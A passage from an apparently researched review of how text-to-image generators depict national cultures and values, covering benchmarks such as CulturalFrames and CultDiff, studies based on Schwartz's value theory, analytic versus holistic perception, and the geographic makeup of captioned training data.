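The most detailed figures come from *CulturalFrames*, which focuses on social life rather than objects. The researchers took descriptions of family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource. A language model turned these descriptions into short prompts, such as "Iranian family praying together at home", and people who knew each culture removed unsuitable ones. This left 983 prompts for ten countries.

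Four generators then made one picture per prompt, except where safety filters blocked the request. Google's Imagen 3 blocked 29.5% of the prompts, mostly because they involved children. Three people from the relevant country scored each picture 0, 0.5 or 1 on how well it matched what the prompt stated (explicit expectations) and what the cultural setting implied (implicit expectations).

Raters gave pictures less than full marks in 44% of ratings. In about 30% of all ratings, they reported a problem with something the prompt stated, and in about 22%, with something it only implied. Some ratings included both problems. The abstract gives these rates as 68% and 49%, but those are percentages of only the ratings below full marks. Raters also saw stereotypes in 10% to 16% of pictures, depending on the generator. They saw only one picture per generator for each prompt, so they could not notice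 stereotypes that appear only when repeated across pictures.

The kind of complaint varied by country. In Canada, Germany, Poland and Brazil, about two-thirds of comments were about things stated in the prompt. In Japan and Iran, only about a third were, and most comments were about missing rituals, clothes or local settings. Chile leaned the same way, though less strongly. These differences don't simply follow WEIRD status, since Chile and Japan both meet the WEIRD criteria used by Zhou and colleagues and Brazil's pattern resembled Germany's.

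Raters in Europe and South America had trouble finding anything in the pictures that was specific to their country, so we also can't conclude that the generators understand Germany or Brazil well. But Imagen 3's pictures of Asian countries formed visually distinct groups, and raters flagged stereotypes most often for Japan and Iran. A generic picture of a European family may therefore pass because it contains nothing wrong, while a picture of a Japanese family contains many specific details that a Japanese viewer can check.

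*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) looks at objects instead. Its test, CultDiff, has three open generators draw 50 landmarks, 50 garments and 50 dishes from each of ten countries. Three people from each country compared the generated pictures with real photographs and rated from 1 to 5 how well the generated pictures matched the description. For the generator FLUX.1, the United States and Britain had the highest description scores in all three categories. The lowest scores were 2.28 for architecture (Azerbaijan), 1.55 for food (South Korea) and 1.54 for clothing (Ethiopia).

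Bayramli and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for "overrepresented" countries, in which they include China and South Korea. But the difference between overrepresented and underrepresented countries was not statistically significant, and China was often near the bottom. The order also changed between generators. Azerbaijan's landmarks ranked first out of ten for similarity to photographs with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but seventh with Stable Diffusion XL. With three raters per country, only the United States' and Britain's high scores for matching descriptions are consistent enough to take seriously. China's low scores suggest that a large population and internet industry do not help much by themselves, perhaps because developers collect mostly English captions.

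### Can users fix a picture by editing it?

If the first picture is wrong, a user can ask for changes. *Exposing Blindspots* tested whether this works by giving image-editing models the same kind of instruction five times in a row, to change the picture to represent a certain subject in a certain country. People from that country compared the original with the versions after one, three and five edits. The scores they gave fell sharply for every country.

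The human score averaged two ratings, one for image quality and one for cultural representation, so part of the fall could come from blur and distortion that build up with any repeated editing. But a separate measure, in which software answered questions about cultural content with help from Wikipedia, also fell. It chose the same best version as the human raters 73.8% of the time and the same worst version 83.7% of the time. This makes it more likely that the images also lost cultural content.

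In a second test, the researchers asked two editors to transform pictures into the "style" of another country. The editors often changed the colors or added obvious symbols but left buildings, objects and clothes much as they were. When the target was in the Global South, people in the pictures frequently kept their original skin color. *Exposing Blindspots* also reports that the edited pictures became less photorealistic, mostly when the target was a country other than the United States. The American prompts also used the word "style", and their results still looked like photographs, so the word's association with painting probably doesn't explain the change alone.

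A third test started with a plain green mannequin and added a background, writing, food, clothes and accessories one at a time. The writing was often gibberish, and picture quality was lowest at the last step. These open editors are therefore not yet a dependable remedy, although more capable commercial ones could do better.

### Can software do the judging?

Recruiting raters in dozens of countries for every new generator is slow and expensive, so researchers would like software to replace them. *CulturalFrames* compared several automatic measures with its human ratings. The best measure had a correlation of .31 with ratings of how well a picture matched its prompt, while the human raters' correlation with one another was only .38. Much of the problem is therefore that people disagree about what a culture should look like, which better software cannot change.

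For image quality, the same measure reached only .17, and one designed to judge quality was close to 0. Another measure generates written reasons for its scores. Language models rated how well these reasons matched the human raters' complaints, and the average was only 2.19 out of 5, so the measure can produce a reasonable score for the wrong reasons.

Training software on cultural judgments has had limited success so far. Bayramli and colleagues trained a measure on their raters' scores, and it reached a correlation of only .18 on new pictures, though this was better than the standard measures. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* describes a model that gave a lower score to a picture with unnatural-looking taiko, which are traditional Japanese drums. General-purpose software overlooks this kind of error, but one example isn't enough to establish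 how often the model is right.

Rege and colleagues also warn that if the judging software and the generator learned from the same web pictures, the software may share the generator's gaps in cultural knowledge and overrate its work. When they tried Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, it often missed details specific to a culture. It praised one picture for Chuseok, a Korean harvest festival, as accurate to Chinese culture.

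CLIPScore, which compares a picture with the words of the prompt, failed differently in *Exposing Blindspots*, staying level or rising during repeated editing while human raters' scores fell. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that the edits were harmless. Software is more reliable on simple questions, such as whether a road is paved, which is one reason to trust the road figures in *GeoDiv* more than an automatic score for "culture".

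### What have newer generators improved?

The generators in these benchmarks are already old. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional raters scored 18 generators from 1 to 10. GPT Image 1, the best generator in *CulturalFrames*, scored 5.25 overall and 4.98 for real-world fidelity, while GPT Image 2 scored 9.10 and 8.80. These scores measure general ability, not cultural accuracy, but they mean that the failure rates above may not describe the best current generators.

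Image generators can improve greatly in general quality but only slightly in cultural accuracy. Rege and colleagues compared how two open generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the much newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, draw rare cultural objects. On a public website where people choose between two pictures, the models' ratings imply that the newer one would win about 93% of the time. But when people judged how likely the pictures were to be found in their own country, the average score rose from 2.72 to 2.99 out of 5. Similarity to real photographs of the object rose from 2.09 to 2.40.

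Generators have improved most clearly at following the prompt. In *CulturalFrames*, GPT Image 1 scored .85 out of 1 on this and Imagen 3 scored .79, while two open generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1, scored .66 and .63. The open generators mostly failed on things the prompt stated. GPT Image 1 made fewer mistakes, split about evenly between stated and unstated expectations. As generators get better at following prompts, failures to meet unstated expectations are likely to make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

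Default images have not improved in the same way. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) gave four generators 1,831 neutral prompts and used a vision-language model to score how stereotyped the pictures were on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Generator | Pictures that match the prompt | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 77.9% | 3.22 |
| Qwen-Image | 87.5% | 3.39 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 98.2% | 3.16 |
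| GPT Image 2 | 99.6% | 3.49 |

GPT Image 2 followed prompts best but had the most stereotyped defaults. A generator can include everything the user asked for and still fill in the rest with clichés. Nano Banana 2 had the lowest stereotype score, but it returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests, mostly ones about race, religion or profession, so its score leaves out many of the prompts most likely to produce stereotypes. The prompts test social stereotypes in general rather than national defaults, and software assigned the scores, so the small differences between generators matter less than the fact that all four scored above 3.

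When prompts name a country, stereotypes seem harder to reduce than plain mistakes. In *CulturalFrames*, the two commercial generators matched prompts better than the open ones, but raters found their images more stereotypical for six of the ten countries. Rege and colleagues also report that generators with higher general quality relied more on cultural stereotypes.

Variety has declined, at least among open generators. *GeoDiv* scored the diversity of objects' appearance at .51 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, .45 for Stable Diffusion 3, .42 for FLUX.1 and .40 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. FLUX.1 also made nearly everything look new and expensive, with an average maintenance rating of 4.73 out of 5. As a result, its pictures showed less contrast between a poor-looking Nigeria and a rich-looking Japan than the other generators' pictures did, but also less variety within each country.

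## Do the images carry WEIRD values and habits of perception?

A generated kitchen can look American by default without reflecting any view about how people should live. To test whether images also carry values and habits of perception, researchers have borrowed two theories from psychology, one about what people consider important and the other about how they look at a scene. For both theories, researchers can compare generated images with existing data on what people in different countries say or draw.

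### Schwartz's theory of values

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identifies ten kinds of value that people in all cultures recognize. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (excitement and novelty) express openness to change, while security, conformity and tradition express the wish to keep things as they are. Achievement and power promote a person's own interests. Benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) promote the interests of others. Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, falls between openness and self-interest.

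Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, where neighboring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. According to Schwartz (2022), people nearly everywhere experience, for example, conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism.

Countries differ little in how they rank these values. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports data from 82 countries in which individuals differed substantially, but most groups had similar average rankings. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that a person's country explains only 2% to 12% of the differences between individuals' values. An image is therefore not WEIRD just because it depicts success or independence.

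People may still disagree about what counts as an example of a value, which psychologists call its instantiation. One person may connect success with a promotion, and another with supporting elderly parents. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to list situations in which a value was important and describe what the people in them were doing. The answers varied so much within each country that few clear differences between countries emerged. One exception was creativity, for which making art came up in 57% of British answers but only 6% of Indian ones.

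In a second study, Brazilian and British students saw examples of this kind and chose the value each one promoted. Students in both countries could recognize the value in most examples, but 83% of the British students matched "living your own life and not following the crowd" with freedom, while 84% of the Brazilians matched it with self-discipline. If countries differ more in their examples of values than in the values themselves, a generator could show WEIRD examples of values that nearly everyone shares.

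### What four generators drew

In 2026, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues published the first large study of value instantiations in generated images. They took the 56 specific values in Schwartz's theory and added related ones, such as "generous", for a total of 70. For each value, they wrote a positive and a negative prompt, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". Four generators each made 50 images for each of the 140 prompts, or 28,000 in total. The generators were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Alibaba's Qwen-Image.

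A vision-language model described the people, clothes, objects, setting and action in each image. Software sorted the descriptions into 121 recurring scenes, and a language model grouped these into 56 broader situations. For example, the situation "office work" includes separate scenes for a man in a suit at a desk and a woman in a suit at a desk. The researchers checked 100 descriptions by hand and found 83 suitably detailed and 17 correct but vague.

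They then calculated the effective number of situations for each value:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of images that show one situation. Suppose that 30 of 50 images of "a successful person" show an office, 10 show a stage and 10 show a library. The shares are .6, .2 and .2, their squares add up to .44, and N is about 2.3. If the three situations were equally common, N would be 3. If 46 images showed an office and the other four each showed something different, N would be only about 1.2, even though the set contains five situations. The measure therefore gives little weight to situations that a user would rarely see.

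Images for positive prompts showed an average of 3.5 situations per value. Achievement values had the fewest (2.3) and benevolence values the most (4.7). For success, 62.8% of the images showed a man in a suit at an office desk. For pleasure, 57.8% showed a woman in swimwear on a beach, a woman lounging in a silk robe with wine, or a woman drinking a cocktail by the sea. Only 1.7% of all positive images showed people with the clothes or tools of a working role, such as scrubs or an apron. Older people appeared in 5.2%, mostly to illustrate wisdom, humility or respect for tradition.

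Some of the scenes are more culturally specific than an office. The most common image of a devout person was a man in a robe praying in a church, and the most common image of a person who believes in equality was a woman holding an LGBTQ protest sign. For respect for tradition, one of Gemini's recurring scenes was a woman in a kimono in a garden. These examples suggest a Western viewpoint that associates faith with Christianity and tradition with other cultures. But churches are also common in Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines, so the first example is better described as Christian than as WEIRD. The study did not record which country or culture the images seemed to show.

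### Comparing the images with people's answers

For 21 of the values, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues compared the images with the British and Indian answers that Hanel and colleagues had collected. They grouped the written answers into situations in the same way and repeatedly drew samples of 50 to match the number of images. The effective number of situations per value was 15.2 for the human answers and 3.5 for the generators. For success, 70.2% of the images showed office work, while people mentioned athletic training (11.9%), exams (8.0%), career advancement (5.3%) and many other situations. For daring, 75.0% of the images showed mountain hiking, compared with 9.0% of the human answers.

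Across all 21 values, the generators produced 45 different situations and the people produced 52. The generators' overall range was nearly as wide, but they linked each value to only a small part of it.

The gap is probably exaggerated, because people and generators had different tasks. Hanel and colleagues asked each person for at least two or three situations per value and allowed up to seven, which encourages varied answers. They also asked when a value matters, not what a person with that value looks like. Success matters in an exam, but few people would draw an exam to show "a successful person". A fairer test would ask 50 illustrators to draw one successful person each, and many of them might also draw a suit. Even if the survey's design doubled the number of different situations people named, correcting for that would still leave more than twice as many as in the images.

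The human answers are also better evidence about Britain than about India. Hanel and colleagues found many of the Indian students' answers, written in English, hard to interpret and left India out of their second study.

A narrow range is not necessarily a WEIRD one, because a generator that always illustrated success with a family dinner would score as low as one that always drew an office. To show whose instantiations the images resemble, the table compares the most common image for each of eight values with the answers that at least half of the British or Brazilian participants gave. A dash means that no answer reached half.

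| Value | Britain | Brazil | Most common image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Making art | – | Man painting |
| Self-discipline | Work | – | Man in a suit at an office desk |
| A varied life | Varied activities at work | – | Men and women sitting together in a park |
| Honesty | Relationships | – | Man in a suit |
| Pleasure | Time with friends and family | Time with friends and family | Woman in a bikini on a beach |
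| Obedience | – | Obeying parents | Man in a suit at an office desk |
| Helpfulness | – | Work | Younger and older adults sitting together outdoors |
| Protecting the environment | – | Putting rubbish in the bin | Man hiking on a mountain |

The images match the British answers for creativity and self-discipline but none of the Brazilian answers. They may also match the British answers for ambition, since 28 of 34 British participants mentioned work and most images of achievement values looked formal and professional. This is some evidence that the generators reproduce a British view of work-related values, although it comes from a few dozen students per value.

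Pleasure is a clear counterexample. Most British participants mentioned friends and most mentioned family, but the generators mainly drew women alone in luxurious surroundings. The prompt may partly explain this, because "a pleasure-seeking person" suggests more indulgence than "pleasure" does. Even so, the images look more like holiday advertisements than either country's answers. This supports the earlier suggestion that generators may learn the conventions of commercial photography rather than the values of the society where the photographs were taken.

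### Do solitary figures show individualism?

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues describe the generators' worldview as individualistic, mainly because 89.0% of the positive images showed one person alone. The prompts asked for "a person", which could have produced this result, so the researchers also tried prompts that didn't mention a person, such as "an image representing success". The share of images showing one person fell from 90.4% to 78.4%, while the share showing groups rose only from 6.7% to 7.7%. The wording of the original prompts therefore explains a small part of the result.

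However, the number of people in a picture is a poor measure of individualism. Someone shown alone may be praying or cooking for relatives, and people at a party may be there for their own enjoyment. Photographers in every country take portraits, and the study did not count the people in real pictures from any society, so we don't know whether 78% is high compared with, say, Korean magazines. The generators also added other people when a value clearly called for them, as they did in 92.2% of the images of a caring person.

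The prompts also named the value, so the study tests how generators illustrate values such as achievement or tradition, but not which values would appear more often if the prompts named none.

The results for Qwen-Image make a purely national explanation unlikely. Across the 21 values in the human comparison, this Chinese generator had the lowest effective number of situations, at 2.2, compared with 2.5 for FLUX.2, 3.8 for Gemini and 5.3 for Stable Diffusion. All of its images of success showed a single situation, which must have been office work because the four generators could not otherwise have averaged 70.2%. FLUX.2, from the German company Black Forest Labs, also showed only office work for success.

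WEIRD training data could still be the cause. Like the Chinese language models discussed earlier, Qwen-Image may share web data or tuning methods with Western models. The office is a familiar sign of success in both Shanghai and Chicago, which could also explain the result. The study did not examine training data or tuning, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Can the generators draw the missing scenes?

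De Rosa Palmini and colleagues also tested whether they could broaden the range of images. They chose the 20 values with the narrowest results and classified the usual scenes by setting, number of people, type of activity and social position. A language model then wrote 20 alternative scenes for each value, using combinations that the generator had underused. One scene for success was a group of people of different ages celebrating at home.

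The researchers introduced the new scenes either by adding their descriptions to the prompt or by leaving the prompt alone and changing its numerical encoding. In the second method, they subtracted the encoding of an empty prompt from that of the new scene and added the result to the unused positions after the prompt's last word. They did this only during roughly the first half of the steps that turn noise into a picture, when the overall composition takes shape.

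Each test set contained 40 images with new scenes and 10 from the original prompt. The effective number of distinct scenes rose from 3.3–7.6, depending on the generator, to 17.3–25.0. Software that rates attractiveness gave FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image almost the same scores as before, but Stable Diffusion's score fell from 5.4 to about 4.1.

Most of this increase follows from the test's design. If all 10 original images were identical and each new description produced two images of one new scene, the effective number would already be about 14. The test therefore shows that the generators can draw the missing scenes when given a description, not that they draw them by default.

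A smaller experiment suggests that Stable Diffusion has learned to associate success with business clothes. The researchers steered its images of "a successful person" toward spending time with family, spending time with friends, and teaching, but the people often still wore suits or other business clothes. When the researchers used the same descriptions without the word "successful", the images had no clear signs of formal or elite status.

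### Analytic and holistic perception

The second theory concerns attention. *Analytic* perception concentrates on the main object, while *holistic* perception takes in the object's surroundings and how things relate. *The Cross‐Cultural Interplay of Visual Attention and Artistic Design in Comics* reports that when people described short animated scenes, Japanese participants were more likely to mention the context and Americans were more likely to focus on objects.

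According to *Culture and Business*, the analytic style dominates in Western Europe and North America, and the holistic style in China, South Korea and Japan. The contrast is therefore between the West and East Asia, not between WEIRD societies and everyone else. Japan and South Korea both meet the WEIRD criteria that Zhou and colleagues used, but the theory classes them as holistic. The theory also makes no direct prediction about pictures from Nigeria or Peru.

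Psychologists have looked for the same contrast in art, mainly by measuring the height of the horizon and counting objects. East Asian landscape painters traditionally showed a scene from above, which puts the horizon near the top and leaves room for many objects below it. European Renaissance painters developed linear perspective, which shows the scene from one person's eye level and usually lowers the horizon.

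*Examining cultural drifts in artworks through history and development* (Nand, Masuda and colleagues, 2014) measured 619 Japanese and 761 European landscapes made between 1600 and 1999. The average horizon was 63% of the way up the Japanese pictures and 48% of the way up the European ones. The paper also describes earlier studies that found similar differences between landscapes drawn by American students and by East Asian students abroad. From about age eight, Japanese children placed the horizon higher than Canadian children did and included more objects in collages.

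These differences may have more to do with artistic training than with perception. Japanese horizons dropped in the late 19th century, when the government promoted Western methods and European artists taught at a new state art school. Japanese and European pictures did not differ in horizon height between 1900 and 1949, though a difference reappeared after 1950. In *Culture and Attention*, horizons also rose with age, from an average of 27% of the picture's height in first graders' drawings to 61% in fourth graders' drawings. An image generator could learn such conventions from pictures without any equivalent of human attention.

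Conventions also vary by type of picture. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (Sabir, Gasper and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Japanese comics often had minimal or blank backgrounds, while American and European comics had detailed ones. A generator trained on many Japanese comics might therefore draw fewer background objects, the opposite of what the landscape studies suggest.

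### An American and a Chinese generator

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared two image generators, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and iRAG, from the Chinese company Baidu, on drawing tasks from this research. They prompted each generator in English and Chinese, and ran each of the four combinations of generator and language 100 times per task.

One task was to draw a landscape with at least a house, a tree, a river, a person and a horizon, with an invitation to add other objects. Another was for the generator to imagine being human and draw a situation in which it had achieved an important goal. The second task tests a related theory, that Americans favor excited forms of happiness and East Asians favor calm ones. Two vision-language models, one American and one Chinese, counted the objects, located the horizon and classified the emotions.

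| Measure | DALL·E 3 | iRAG | Pattern in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra objects per landscape | 11.5 | 8.1 | More in East Asia |
| Height of the horizon | 52% | 51% | Higher in East Asia |
| Images of excited success | 113 | 79 | More in the United States |
| Images of calm success | 2 | 41 | More in East Asia |

In the landscapes, the American generator added more objects and placed the horizon higher, which is the reverse of the human pattern. The images of success did follow the human pattern, with more excitement from DALL·E 3 and far more calm from iRAG.

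The difference in horizons was statistically significant but tiny, at about 14 pixels in an image 1,024 pixels high. That is a little over 1% of the height, compared with 14 percentage points between Japanese and European paintings. Both generators' averages were closer to the European figure than to the Japanese one. Western training pictures could explain this, but so could photography, because a level camera puts the horizon near the middle of the frame wherever the photographer comes from.

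The difference in objects was much larger, but it may have nothing to do with perception. DALL·E 3 automatically rewrites prompts, a step Hu and colleagues do not mention. Given a prompt that invites extra objects, the language model doing the rewriting could easily add birds, flowers and a boat before the generator starts drawing. It could also turn "succeeded" into a cheering crowd. This is an inference that no one has tested, but it could explain both the extra objects and the extra excitement. Researchers could check by saving the rewritten prompts and counting the objects in them.

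Prompt language had mixed effects. Chinese prompts led to more objects than English ones (10.7 against 8.9), consistent with the human pattern, but made no significant difference to the horizon. For success, the effect of language on emotion went against the human pattern. Even the result for objects is uncertain, because Hu and colleagues gave the judging models their instructions in the language of the original prompt, and the judges may have counted more objects when working in Chinese.

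Hu and colleagues conclude that AI systems have an unstable "machine culture" of their own, rather than reflecting the culture of their developers or of the prompt's language. The experiment is too limited to support such a broad claim about images. It compared one generator from each country and used one prompt per task, and no human checked the judging models' work. The differences could come from any of the many ways DALL·E 3 and iRAG differ as products. The results are still evidence against a simple version of the critics' case, that an American generator draws a few prominent objects against a sparse background because Americans look at the world that way.

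### Do tests on language models help?

Image generators often depend on language models, so evidence that these models have an analytic or holistic style would also be relevant, but the results so far conflict. As described earlier, Atari and colleagues found that a GPT model grouped words much as people in several WEIRD countries do. In *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a similar task and found the opposite. Both models usually paired things by relationship, such as trains with tracks, and did so more often than people in most Chinese provinces.

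Hu and colleagues' language tasks also gave conflicting results. OpenAI's GPT-4o paired words by relationship more often than Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the reverse of the human pattern. But when the models described pictures, ERNIE mentioned more background objects than GPT-4o (12.3 against 8.7), which matches the human pattern. A model with a stable style of perception should give more consistent results.

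Differences between languages can also be mistaken for differences in perception. Sabir and colleagues classified captions as holistic if they began with the background and analytic if they began with the main object. GPT-4o's captions were holistic 28.6% of the time in Japanese and 19.8% in English, which seems to fit the theory. But when the researchers machine-translated human-written English captions into Japanese, the holistic share rose from 12.3% to 27.5%. The pictures and the people describing them were the same, so the change must have come from translation, probably because Japanese puts words in a different order.

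## Where do the training images come from?

The argument that generated images reflect WEIRD values assumes that most training pictures come from WEIRD societies. Web addresses offer only a rough check of this. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examined LAION-2B-en, the English-captioned part of LAION-5B, an open collection of 5.8 billion captioned web pictures. About 77.5% of its addresses ended in .com, compared with 0.7% in Germany's .de and 0.4% in France's .fr. In random samples from this and four other English collections, most pages came from servers in the United States, and most of the rest from other English-speaking countries. But a shop in Lagos can rent a server in Virginia, so we can't tell from the address where someone took the picture.

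Software that guesses a country from the picture alone does badly on everyday scenes. *Where Do Images Come From?* tested one such program, GeoCLIP. Its guess matched the country in the caption for 55% of road pictures, but only 20% of kitchen pictures and 10% of jewelry pictures. The researchers, several of whom also ran the 2023 ratings study, therefore used the captions to identify countries.

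### From caption to country

They chose 20 common subjects, including houses, kitchens, cars, roads, beaches and wedding dresses. For each one, they took up to a million captions containing the word from each English collection they studied. A caption such as "Car on Rent in Vadodara with Driver" then went through four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out the place name, "Vadodara".
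2. Software looked the name up in GeoNames, a large database of places, and retrieved the ten closest matches with their countries.
3. Gemini read the caption again alongside those matches and predicted the country, India. It gave no country if the caption named no place or only a vague region such as the Caribbean.
4. A classifier checked that the picture showed a car. This step matters because a caption that mentions a house may belong to a picture of the people who live in it. The researchers trained the classifier on about 600 pictures per subject, each labeled by three people.

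The model is useful because place names are ambiguous. "Cambridge" could be in England or Massachusetts, and "Buffalo" could be a city or an animal. Matching words against a list of places found 28% of the locations in 5,000 LAION captions that the researchers had labeled by hand. The full method found 93%, and 91% of its answers were correct. It did about as well on sentences about towns in ten countries with small economies, such as Botswana and Tajikistan, so missed place names are unlikely to explain low figures for Africa or South America.

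The method finds the place a caption names, which may not be where the picture came from. One caption reads "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary", but the supplier could easily have used a stock photograph from elsewhere. A British tourist's photograph of Nairobi counts as Kenyan. *Where Do Images Come From?* cites a finding that web pictures of African countries often reflect Western perspectives. The share of pictures taken by people in Africa could therefore be lower than the share that shows Africa.

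### Which places appear most

The researchers studied three collections of images with English captions. Two of them, Re-LAION2B-en and DataComp1B, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Re-LAION2B-en is a safer re-release of LAION-2B-en. Google gathered the third collection, Conceptual Captions 12M, with its own software.

Across the three collections, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place. Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounted for 3.8%, and South America, which has about a twentieth, accounted for 1.8%. The table gives each continent's percentage of the captions that named a place, averaged across subjects. Its last two columns cover captions in other languages from the same LAION project.

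| Continent | Re-LAION2B-en | DataComp1B | Conceptual Captions | Spanish captions | Japanese captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 14.7 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 40.9 | 10.3 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 70.4 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 1.4 |

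Each of the three English collections drew between 70.8% and 77.2% of its located captions from 15 countries, and 12 of those countries were the same in all three. Since Google used its own software for Conceptual Captions, the pattern is probably not specific to Common Crawl.

The regional split varies widely by subject. In Re-LAION2B-en, 57.2% of the located kitchens were in North America, but 60.8% of the located houses were in Europe. British property advertisements may explain Europe's high share of houses, since the advertisements usually name a town. One caption advertises a four-bedroom detached house in Rochester.

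A country's share of captions rose with the size of its economy, with a correlation of .82 across the three collections. The paper takes this to mean that wealthier countries appear more often, but a country can also have a large economy because it has many people. In Re-LAION2B-en alone, the correlation was .84 with total output and only .22 with output per person. This only weakly supports the "Rich" in WEIRD, which describes how well off a society is. The correlations with population (.26) and the number of internet users (.34) were also weak, perhaps because people in many populous countries write most of their captions in languages other than English.

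### Comparing the captions with real houses, cars and beaches

Since world population is a poor reference distribution for subjects such as cars and beaches, the researchers also compared each country's share of the captions with its share of the real thing, for eight subjects. They called a country overrepresented if its share of captions was at least 1.5 times its real-world share, and underrepresented if it was less than two-thirds of it. These are the results for six of the subjects in Re-LAION2B-en:

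| Subject | Real-world measure | Countries underrepresented | Countries overrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | Households | 47.5% | 14.5% |
| Car | Motor vehicles | 47.1% | 21.1% |
| Beach | Length of coastline | 39.1% | 36.9% |
| Road | Size of road network | 23.9% | 38.0% |
| Mountain | Average elevation | 56.2% | 14.1% |
| Jewelry | Jewelry exports | 14.1% | 70.8% |

The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented. DataComp1B was somewhat closer to reality for houses and cars, where it underrepresented 38.8% and 39.9% of countries, respectively.

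These percentages give Tuvalu and India equal weight, so they don't measure how many people live in underrepresented countries. Several of the real-world measures are also imprecise. Coastlines include cliffs and ice, which inflates the number of beaches expected from Canada or Norway. The source for cars lists vehicles per person, which must be multiplied by a country's population to find its share of the world's cars. The result for houses is the most trustworthy, because the number of households is close to the number of homes.

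### What happens when the captions are not in English

English-speaking countries are prominent partly because of how developers select data, since the three main collections contain English captions. The researchers also translated Spanish, Japanese, Greek and Hindi captions and put them through the same steps. South America's share was 26.4% in the Spanish captions, and Asia's was 70.4% in the Japanese captions and 92.6% in the Hindi.

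Adding languages would not fully correct the geographic imbalance. Europe still had the largest share of the Spanish captions, although most Spanish speakers live in the Americas. Africa had a smaller share of the Spanish, Japanese and Hindi captions than of the English ones. Finding more pictures of Africa would probably require languages that the study did not include, or a deliberate search for such pictures.

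English captions are also much less common on the web than in many training sets. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) estimates that English accounts for about a third of the captioned pictures in a random web crawl. *DataComp* (2023) reports that English is the most common language in its unfiltered pool, which is consistent with that estimate. English captions become the majority after developers filter the pool with a caption-matching model, because such models tend to favor English.

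Nguyen and colleagues tested the value of the pictures this filtering discards. They translated the captions of 128 million web pictures into English and filtered the pictures again, which let in many more that originally had captions in other languages. They then trained picture-recognition models on the old and new selections, with the same amount of computing. On GeoDE, the collection of everyday photographs from many countries, the new selection improved accuracy by 4.2% on average and by 5.5% for Africa. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues likewise found in *No Filter* (2024) that keeping only pictures with English captions harmed models' understanding of other cultures and put poorer communities at a disadvantage.

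Both experiments concern models that recognize pictures, so they don't measure what a generator would draw. They are still relevant because Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, which also recognizes pictures.

### Does a country with more pictures get more variety?

*Where Do Images Come From?* measures variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different pictures a set contains. Software compares every pair of pictures and records their similarity in a table, or matrix. The score is

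V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that matrix divided by the number of pictures. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarize how the similarity is distributed. If 100 pictures were 50 copies of one road and 50 copies of a completely different road, two eigenvalues would be .5 and the rest 0, so V would be 2. If all 100 were identical, V would be 1.

In Re-LAION2B-en, countries with more pictures of a subject tended to have more varied ones, but the average correlation was only .54. The correlation ranged from .25 for apartments to .93 for valleys. The average in DataComp1B was .67.

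Norway and Mexico are an exception to the trend. Re-LAION2B-en had 715 pictures of Norwegian roads and 274 of Mexican ones, but the Mexican pictures scored 13.98 for variety and the Norwegian ones 8.82. The Norwegian captions mostly described mountains, scenic views and bridges, while the Mexican ones covered a wider range of themes, including police and migrants. So a model could learn a narrow, scenic view of Norway, a rich Western country, even from a fairly large number of pictures. But the higher score doesn't mean the Mexican pictures represent the country better, since variety can come from news reports about crime and migration.

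The variety score can also rise when generated pictures are wrong. The researchers found 30,818 images of American kitchens in their sample and 144 of Moroccan ones. When they generated pictures of kitchens in both countries, the Moroccan pictures scored higher (2.52 against 1.67), partly because some were set outdoors and some contained no kitchen.

The number of captions that mention something also doesn't reliably predict how well a generator draws it. Rege and colleagues counted how often the names of the cultural objects they studied appeared in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. They expected people to rate pictures of frequently named objects higher, but the correlations were low for art and architecture. They suspect that many of these objects were too rare in the captions for the counts to be informative.

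### What near-zero recall means

A generator can draw convincing pictures of a country but leave out most of what the country looks like. Precision measures how realistic the pictures are, and recall measures how much of the real variety they cover. To calculate both, software turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Precision is the share of generated pictures whose lists are close to those of real pictures, and recall is the share of real pictures whose lists are close to those of generated ones.

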